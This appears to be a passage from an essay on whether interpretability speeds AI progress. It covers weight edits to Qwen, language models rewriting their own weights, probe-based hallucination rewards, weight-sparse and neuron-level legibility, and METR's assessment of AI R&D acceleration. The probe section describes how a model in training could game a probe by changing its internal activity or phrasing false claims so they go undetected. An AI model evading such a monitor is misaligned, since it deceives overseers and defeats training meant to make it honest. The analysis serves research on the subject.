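The original post did not compare Astra's edit with training an equally small set of weights. Syed (2026) made that comparison in *A Bias in Disguise*, in a project whose computing cost about $49. Syed had Qwen answer practice problems with thinking off, kept the correct answers and rewrote them as finished pieces of thinking. Syed then trained Qwen on them, adjusting only the weights that the error was most sensitive to.

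With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen scored 15.4 per cent in thinking mode before training. Adjusting 140 weights raised this to 39.0 per cent, and adjusting 1,398 raised it to 42.9 per cent. Training on fifty practice answers produced most of the gain and took about two minutes on one graphics chip. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3 per cent, so the choice of weights matters for an edit of that size. But training 139,750 random weights worked as well as training carefully chosen ones. Astra's edit is about that large, so it depends less on choosing the right weights than "0.016 per cent of the weights" suggests.

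Syed also worked out why so few weights are enough. Many networks add a fixed number, the b in the formula for a neuron, at each step. Qwen3.5-0.8B's layers have no such term, so they have no direct way to shift their output by the same amount at every token. The training found a substitute in a few internal signals that hardly vary. One of them averages 2.24 and typically strays from that by only 0.18. If training changes the weights leading out of this signal by Δ, the network adds about 2.24 × Δ at every token, much as a fixed term would:

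constant shift in a layer ≈ sum over its steady signals of (average value × change in outgoing weights)

To test this, Syed first trained a version in which only the weights leading out of four such signals could change. Syed then added three fixed lists of numbers to the unedited model, one in each of the first three layers. On 96 problems, the model with these lists scored 45.8 per cent, against 42.7 for the trained version and 11.5 for the unedited model. The explanation therefore holds for the core of the edit, but it came after training had found the edit. With gated attention, too, the improvement came before the explanation.

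In a test relevant to elicitation, Syed showed the unedited model the edited model's reasoning, up to the point where the edited model had stopped. In 94 per cent of cases the unedited model also gave stopping a probability above one half. It could recognise a finished answer but rarely reached one on its own. The edit did not make the model better at mathematics with thinking off, where every version scored between 40.2 and 41.4 per cent.

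At Astra's limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit did better than Syed's, with 52.1 per cent against 45.7. Below 16,000 tokens Syed's was well ahead. The two edits fail in opposite ways, which is easiest to see by splitting the score:

score = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are right

| Edit | Finished | Right when finished | Score | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
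| Astra's | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra's plus Syed's larger edit at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

The middle column isn't enough to measure skill, because a model that finishes only the easier problems will look accurate. But the combined edit finishes more answers than either edit alone, and about two thirds of those are right. Its score of 62.2 per cent is also well above any reported for the unedited model with thinking off, so unlike the gain from Astra's edit alone, this one can't be matched by changing that setting. Syed chose half strength from three values based on results from the test itself, so 62.2 is probably a little high. Quarter strength gave 59.8 per cent, which suggests that most of the gain is real.

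The combination probably doesn't add a new ability. One edit pushes against a single direction and the other is, at least in part, a constant shift, which leaves hardly any room in either for new mathematical knowledge. It seems more likely that Qwen's original training had taught it to benefit from long reasoning, and that looping had hidden this. Still, the result is a reason not to treat elicitation as trivial, because two simple edits, neither based on much understanding, together drew better performance from the model than its own developers had got from its default mode.

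### A model that edits itself

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) let four sizes of Qwen3.5 edit themselves. The models had access to their own weights and their graded answers on practice problems, along with 20 runs for tests or for reading their internal activity. The software blocked ordinary training. This experiment comes closest yet to the scenario in which an AI could improve itself by reading its own workings.

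The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to themselves and could no longer solve anything. Only the 27-billion model succeeded. In one session, about 80 per cent of its practice answers hit the token limit, but 96 per cent of the finished ones were right. The model therefore compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers to find the direction in which they differed. It first tried removing this direction in a late layer, where the difference was largest, but its tests showed that this did harm. It then removed 5 per cent of the direction at layer 8, which helped. On 490 new problems, its accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

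Fan and colleagues then had the software test each edit on reserved problems and show the model the result before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted one in three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8 per cent, and another raised it by 4.0 points.

The largest gain, 6.6 points, came from adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. The setting affects how quickly those layers discard earlier text, and discarding it faster may make it harder for the model to repeat itself. The most detailed analysis, a careful comparison of finished and unfinished answers, looks much more like interpretability but had gained only 1.1 points. The two results come from different procedures and a few sessions, so they don't prove that crude edits are better. But they are consistent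 with Astra's logs, in which most of the improvement came from testing.

The gain is again mostly elicitation, since fewer answers ran out of tokens. In one case the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the token limit. Each of the eight sessions also began from the original weights, and the latest accepted edit replaced the one before, so the sessions were separate attempts and not yet a loop in which each improvement helps to find the next. Such a loop would need gains that build on one another, but the gain from stopping a model's rambling can't be repeated once the rambling is fixed.

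A second task required more diagnosis. Fan and colleagues took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problem. They told the original model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. It searched the matrices for outliers and found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix, while no other matrix had one above 163 times. The model flagged the damaged matrix but also 19 healthy ones as possibly corrupt, and it capped the extreme weights in all 20. This raised the copy's accuracy from 0 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for an undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0 per cent.

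The repair worked outside mathematics too. On six sets of problems about images, which the model had not used in finding the repair, the copy's score rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent. This is impressive debugging, and tools that find faults this quickly could save engineers time. But Fan and colleagues had planted the fault themselves, and a weight a thousand times too large is very easy to spot. Any remaining inefficiencies in a well-trained model will be harder to find.

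*Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) extends the approach to looped transformers, which pass their activity through the same layers several times. More passes should give better answers, but accuracy falls when the model makes more passes than it did in training. A frontier model read the weights to look for the cause, then rewrote the part that turns internal activity into output. One symptom was the constant repetition of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which the edit nearly eliminated.

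### Writing a network from nothing

The other experiments by Takehi and colleagues come closer to creating abilities. In one, a small network had learned to drive a simulated car but never got past a ramp where the car had to back up before jumping. Astra read the weights without any tools and edited 3.5 per cent of them. The network failed in all 256 attempts before the edit and succeeded in all 1,024 afterwards. This is the best candidate here for a new ability gained from reading a network, though it is one edit to one tiny network.

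Astra also wrote complete networks without training them. For a simplified version of the video game Breakout, it wrote all the weights in a single reply. This network averaged 517 points, while one that the researchers had trained for 500 million steps averaged 25. Astra's network scored about the same as the trained one in a second game, and about 60 per cent as much in a third. For Go on a small board, Astra wrote a network with 1.5 million weights. It beat a trained network of the same size in 70 to 79 per cent of games when Astra could test its work, and in 26 to 43 per cent when it couldn't.

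These networks meet one condition of Bushnaq's test, because Astra set the weights without numerical optimisation. But Maier explains that Astra first designed an ordinary program, such as one that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then converted it into weights. The same program written as plain code would presumably have played just as well. Breakout has a short solution that any programmer could give, but nobody knows of one for GPT-2.

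Astra's ability to read networks was more uneven. It found every copying head (an attention head that repeats earlier text) in three small language models with no false alarms, using a method that Anthropic's researchers had already published. It failed in all four attempts to tell a model that flatters its users from one that doesn't when it had only the weights. Once it could watch the models process text it had chosen, it succeeded on all three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

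Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that presenting all of this together misrepresents the Qwen result. Astra read raw weights in some experiments, but the Qwen one relied on Python programs and tests. This distinction matters for transparency because, although Astra understood the networks it had designed and could locate well-known structures in others, it has not shown that it can read what training has put into a language model and write a better version.

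### Steering a base model towards reasoning

The best-known evidence that a model can hold a large hidden ability comes from research on reasoning models. To make one, companies take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further, usually by rewarding correct answers. It then does much better on hard problems. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this improvement comes from new skills.

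They used a sparse autoencoder to sort what reasoning models do into types of step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each type they found a direction that makes a base model take that kind of step. Then they let the base model solve problems and added the right direction at the right moments, without changing any weights. The measure of success was

share of the gap closed = (steered model − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

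In tests on GSM8K and MATH-500 problems with three base models and four reasoning models, steering a base model closed up to 91 per cent of the gap between its score and the reasoning model's, while acting on only about 12 per cent of tokens. For example, if a base model scored 60 and the reasoning model 90, a steered score of 87 would close 90 per cent of the gap.

The 91 per cent figure is the best case, and it still depended on the trained reasoning model, whose internal activity determined which direction to add and when. The experiment therefore does not offer a way to skip reasoning training. It suggests that this training mostly teaches a model when to use skills it has already learned from text. Eliciting those skills matters commercially, because reasoning models are much more useful than base models. The experiment also shows that ordinary training is already very good at elicitation,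 since developers got the whole gain by rewarding right answers before interpretability research explained it.

A harder test would be to steer a model to outperform the best reasoning model that training has produced. A steered model that closes 91 per cent of the gap to a reasoning model still performs worse than that model.

### Using a model's knowledge to train it

Goodfire's plan for intentional design is to use interpretability during training, where simply deleting an unwanted direction fails, as McGrath found with the pirate talk. Deletion can work on a finished model. Astra's edit removed the looping direction from Qwen and tripled the model's accuracy on practice problems, and the change lasted because no further training followed. Training constantly pushes a network to bring back whatever reduces its error, so methods that work on finished models may not work during training.

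Goodfire has tested one version of its plan on hallucination, which is when a model states false things as facts. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad and colleagues at the company used probes, small classifiers that read a single property off a model's internal activity, to pick out claims the model seemed to be making up. They then trained the model by rewarding it for correcting or withdrawing those claims. The reward also came from a probe, so nobody had to check every fact by hand. The resulting version of Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized Google model, was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original when run with the probes, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks.

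The probe that sets the reward reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can change the probe's reading only by writing different text. If the probe read the model in training instead, that model could earn rewards by changing its internal activity until the probe detected nothing, and go on making things up. Using a frozen copy prevents this, which is the easiest way to cheat, but the model might still learn to phrase false claims in ways that the probe doesn't flag. Safety researchers also disagree about whether anyone should train on such signals at all.

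The useful information came from the model itself, since a probe can detect a likely falsehood only if the model's activity already reflects some doubt. Training taught the model to act on knowledge it already had, so this is elicitation too. But unlike in the Qwen case, interpretability also gave developers an easy way to estimate whether claims with no answer key are true, which is hard to do in ordinary training. If that worked for many other qualities that are hard to grade, it could become a lasting improvement in how developers train models, and so a rate gain.

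The claim that it will is still a forecast, made by Goodfire itself. Reducing hallucinations in one 12-billion-parameter model doesn't test McGrath's larger expectation that models will learn from fewer examples.

### Learning from a model instead of improving it

People could also learn from what a model knows. Hubinger's 2019 post describes Olah's idea, now known as microscope AI, of training a model to predict something well, then studying what it has learned and using that knowledge directly instead of letting the model act. If the model had discovered something about how to build AI, researchers could use that too.

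The best test so far used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for concepts, in the form of directions that separate the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from example positions and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

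The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster first tried puzzles that illustrated some of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the second set of puzzles than in the first.

It is remarkable that grandmasters could learn anything from a network's internals when chess already has centuries of theory, but the evidence is thin. With only four participants, one can't tell how much they learned about specific concepts and how much they got used to the kind of moves AlphaZero plays. The lessons also consisted of positions and moves, with no rules put into words, so it is unclear what a researcher in another field would write down. Any new ability belonged to the players, and AlphaZero was no stronger afterwards.

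For take-off, the chess case is encouraging mainly as a proof of concept. Chess has a clear measure of success and experts who can learn a pattern from a few examples, whereas a model's knowledge of AI research would be spread over many subjects. It may also be easier to ask the model in words for a better training method than to extract one from its internal activity.

### Effect sizes and the frontier

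Raw scores are a poor basis for comparing these gains, because some kinds of model improve with almost any intervention. Syed cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which training with random rewards raised an older Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Since rewards that carry no information about the answers can produce nearly three quarters of a gain, a jump of 20 or even 40 points is weak evidence of how well anyone understood the model.

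A fairer comparison is with the best alternative that needs little compute. By that comparison, Astra's 40-point gain roughly disappears, because turning thinking off does as well. Steering recovered most, but not all, of the gain from reasoning training, and it needed a trained reasoning model. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's scored about 10 points higher than either the better edit alone or the rerun's best score with thinking off, but one of the two edits came from gradient training. Perhaps nothing that needs as little compute would match the 27-billion-parameter model's 6.6-point gain, but Syed's results give reason to suspect that a few minutes of ordinary training would produce something similar. Only the hallucination experiment relied on a model's internals for information that would otherwise have been hard to get.

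None of the experiments improved a frontier model. GPT-6 Astra edited models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the largest open ones. The biggest language model to gain from an edit had 27 billion weights. Leading companies also spend heavily on removing faults such as looping before release, so their models probably have less to gain from such repairs. Their gains may be closer to Gemma's, which was less than one point.

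There is no public result at the frontier partly because outsiders can't edit the weights of closed models. Elicitation has a ceiling, but it could still matter because nobody knows how far below their ceilings the strongest models are. An edit like Astra's also needs no new training run. If a frontier model already doing research had a large hidden ability, bringing it out would be the kind of sudden one-time gain that a large stock of chips makes dangerous. So far, experiments have found such abilities mainly in small models with an obvious fault and in base models not yet trained to reason.

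## Whether understandable models are weaker or stronger

A company that wants transparency could build models that are easier to understand, instead of analyzing finished ones. The effect on the pace of progress depends on whether making models easier to understand makes them less capable. If it does, companies that insist on understandable models will progress more slowly than those that don't. If more capable models tend to be easier to understand, strong transparency could arrive at about the time a take-off starts, which is when it would have to arrive to make a fast take-off harder to manage.

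Casper expects understandable models to be weaker, since most known ways of making a network interpretable harm its performance. OpenAI has the best measurement of this loss so far, and the loss is very large.

### A model built to be read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had just a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

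To measure how understandable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while holding its loss (the prediction error that training reduces) at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models (ordinary models, with hardly any zero weights) that predicted text equally well.

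The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail to recognise that it was inside a nested list. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Strong transparency includes being able to predict a model's behaviour from its workings, and here that worked for one small behaviour, even in models that were not designed to be understandable.

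Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, a company that switched to sparse models would lose two to three years of progress. Some of the inefficiency comes from fixable problems, such as neurons that stop responding during training. But Gao and colleagues think fundamental constraints will keep sparse models from ever approaching the efficiency of dense ones, and that sparse models are unlikely to reach the frontier.

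When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the models became easier to read but worse at predicting. When they held the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the whole model larger, the models became both easier to read and more capable. So a developer can improve both, but only by paying for a much larger model. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

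Developers might avoid most of the slowdown from sparse models by keeping the dense model and using a sparse one only to explain it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple translators between their internal activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for whether a quotation mark was single or double and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. If the method scaled, users would run the fast dense model and use the slow sparse one only when they wanted to study something.

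### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A second figure also looks like a price of legibility but measures something else. Researchers run a trained model up to some layer, replace the activity there with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and let the later layers continue. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the loss rises. They then work out how good a model they have left:

share retained = computing power to train a new model with the same loss ÷ computing power used to train the original

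*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the share was 10 per cent for GPT-4. In 2024 Bushnaq guessed that most sparse autoencoders retained between 1 and 10 per cent. Those figures are for replacing the activity at a single layer. Tracing a circuit through a model means replacing the activity at several layers at once, which could lower the share further.

Many papers used a kinder measure, which is one reason the size of the problem surprised people:

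loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with the activity deleted − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, and deleting the whole layer's activity raises it to 12. The loss recovered is 95 per cent, which is high only because deleting the activity does so much damage. The last small reductions in loss take most of the computing power used in training, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 can undo most of that training.

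More recent work suggests that part of the problem is that sparse autoencoders copy a model's activations rather than its computation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested them on a model designed so that its true features were known. A sparse autoencoder could in principle have represented those features exactly, but the features it learned had an average similarity to the true ones of only 0.37 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which imitates a layer's computation by learning to predict its output from its input, did better on every measure, although its task is harder.

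*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits up the weights instead of the activity. Replacing all four layers of neurons in a small language model at once raised the loss less with this method than with transcoders at the same sparsity. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers trained their method to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to copy each layer separately. Still, this is the kind of progress one would expect if the poor scores came more from the tools than from the models.

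The 10 per cent therefore measures how much the explanation misses. Studying GPT-4 left the original as capable as before, and OpenAI's customers never had to use a version with a sparse autoencoder inside it. Gabriel Goh's test is that a readable version should be able to replace the network with no loss of accuracy, and the reconstruction fails it badly. Even passing the test wouldn't prove much, because a list of every neuron's exact activity reconstructs a layer perfectly, and until recently hardly anyone thought such a list was readable.

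### Crisper concepts in better models

In 2019, Chris Olah guessed that models' concepts get crisper up to about human level and more alien after that, which suggests that stronger models can be easier to understand, up to a point. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he expected very simple models, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, to be easy to read, and somewhat larger ones to be messy. He thought these larger models would be messy because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes.

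His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. A comparison of two networks is little evidence for a curve. Hubinger also suspected that the decline beyond human level reflects the limits of human readers, and that people with strong AI assistance might not encounter it.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Engineers have since changed the architecture of image networks to help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

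This contradicts the usual explanation for messy neurons, which is superposition. In that account, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same ones. The groupings would then be nearly arbitrary, so researchers would have to separate the features before they could study anything.

If superposition made neurons in InceptionV1 respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts, smaller versions of the network should have more of these neurons. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

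He also withdraws the standard example of superposition, a circuit he helped find in which InceptionV1 seems to spread its car feature over neurons that detect dogs. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should recombine the pieces to recover it, and he now says that none do. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. A famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

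Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated, but each developed from the one before.

His numbers for language models are rougher. OpenAI's automated 2023 study, which he started, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. From preliminary audits of that model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with trillions of weights.

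If Cammarata is right, performance and legibility do go together, as Olah said, but probably not for the reason he gave. The legibility of the image networks depended little on their size and heavily on their architecture. The same architectural changes that helped deep layers learn also made them legible. Since those changes caused both improvements, it doesn't follow that making a network more legible would make it perform better.

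The essay also doesn't rule out the decline in interpretability that Olah expected beyond human level. If a model has alien concepts, it probably uses them for things that people can't do, so they might rarely show up in a survey of typical neurons on ordinary text.

### What critics reply

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent conflict less than they appear to, because researchers can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still know very little about how the neurons work together.

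The charge that it was a hunch became weaker in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they switched off the 92.2 per cent of expert neurons that responded most weakly at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

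They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only this description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. It could also simulate the neuron's strong responses well enough to repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The 95 per cent is less impressive because random passages are seldom close to a neuron's subject. Simulation is a fairer test of understanding, but it covers only one neuron at a time and only its strong responses. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really do have unrelated functions.

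Researchers outside Goodfire have found some of the same things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of a sparse autoencoder's features. An Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in response to both a question about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel (the apostle John). Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

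These findings could still depend on the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn on the spot, and on attempts to get round its safety training. This is a serious gap for oversight, because ordinary text seldom produces the behaviour that people most need to predict.

Size is another difficulty. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons rises in every dense family:

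| Family | Sizes (weights) | Increase in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

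The amount to explain grows much more slowly than the model does, which is encouraging in one way. But 286,000 neurons for a single token is far more than a person can follow. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the biggest Gemma model has about 400 times as many pairs as the smallest. Allowing a 2.9 per cent rise in loss is also more generous for larger models, because the rise probably undoes a larger share of what a strong model's training achieved. A stricter comparison might therefore show the number of neurons rising faster.

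### Neurons may be clean where connections are not

The strongest reason to think that superposition still matters comes from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. This list has far fewer numbers than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where there is far more need for it, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

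Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this would make a model hard to read even if every feature were clear. Suppose one feature writes to the residual stream and another reads from it. The strength of the connection between them is roughly

connection = overlap between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads

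When a model has many more features than dimensions, the features' directions can't all be at right angles, so even unrelated features have nonzero connections. Turner and colleagues call these accidental connections interference weights. They are useless or harmful to the model, but someone reading the weights could mistake them for part of the algorithm. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

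Sparse and dense models differ most in how interpretable their individual weights are. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. So a dense model may have interpretable neurons joined by weights that mostly can't be interpreted individually. Olah's second step, understanding the connections, would then still be hard after the first had become fairly easy.

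### How close strong transparency is, and what it would save

The work on neurons makes strong transparency more likely than it looked in 2024, when running GPT-4 through the best tool cut its performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. The neuron work removes a step that lost much of the information, and AI agents can already do the labelling. But nobody has yet used these descriptions to rebuild a whole model, or even one full layer, at close to its original performance. Bushnaq's test is to write GPT-2 by hand, and a catalogue of neurons isn't enough for that because it doesn't show how the neurons fit together.

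The same work makes one route to a large efficiency gain less likely. The tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan imagined depended on a breakthrough on superposition. If neurons are already clean, there is little superposition among them to solve. If they are not, then under the hypothesis Gao and colleagues describe, a dense model is a compressed version of a larger, sparser one, and the readable version is the larger one, which takes more compute to run. Removing harmful connections caused by interference in the residual stream should still help somewhat. But training already tends to weaken such connections, so those that remain may be unavoidable in a narrow stream, and engineers already know how to widen it.

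Tigges and colleagues could switch off 92.2 per cent of neurons, but a rough calculation suggests that skipping them would save too little computation to justify the loss in performance. Each neuron has three lists of weights. Two determine how strongly it responds, and the third determines what it adds to the output. A program must use the first two to find out which neurons are weak, so it can skip only the third. This saves 0.922 × ⅓, or about 31 per cent of the arithmetic in those layers. Suppose that ten times more training lowers the loss by 10 per cent. The 2.9 per cent rise in loss from skipping the neurons then leaves a model about as good as one trained with a little over half the computing power. A developer could improve this trade-off by predicting the weak neurons in advance or training the model to do without them, but chips are also poor at skipping scattered weights.

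Readability might be more useful for finding faults in a design. If Cammarata is right, the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 was a sign that the layer wasn't learning properly, and engineers could not have identified the faulty layer from the loss alone. An agent that scored every layer of a small test model for readability might find such faults early. In the one documented case, though, engineers had fixed the architecture before anyone knew how to interpret the unreadable layer.

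## What is speeding up research inside AI companies

If AI companies were already using interpretability to build stronger models, it should be among the reasons their research is getting faster. The best evidence about those reasons is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR saw internal data that AI companies normally keep private.

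### What METR could see

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

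METR asked whether capabilities inside Anthropic were growing faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. Unreleased models mattered a great deal for the first question because a company may use a model for research long before releasing it, or never release it. Public launches therefore give an incomplete picture of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for its unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR neither requested nor received access to try these models itself.

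### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in the two periods:

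relative pace = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

| Basis | Relative pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval in the first row is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

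For take-off, it matters whether this was a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the pace of progress. METR thought the newest unreleased models made a lasting increase look more plausible, but it also noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the change. A forum user redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a mixture also fits well, with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived and then progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If the jump was worth about three months of progress at the earlier pace, this mixture gives about the same total progress over one year as a steady 1.9 times that pace, but the two would diverge later. A single discovery about training could cause such a jump, but so could a decision to train a bigger model, and Mythos models are larger than the ones before them.

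### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI has added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Neither explanation involves understanding what happens inside a neural network.

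In informal polls on Slack, employees said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it were accurate, it would be compatible with a mere doubling of overall progress, because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

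Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes about twice as fast. Making that 55 per cent infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup to only about 2.2 times. Any further speedup would have to come from the other 45 per cent, such as time spent waiting for training runs.

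Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures for the work that AI does speed up. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and the fourfold estimate is probably somewhat too high.

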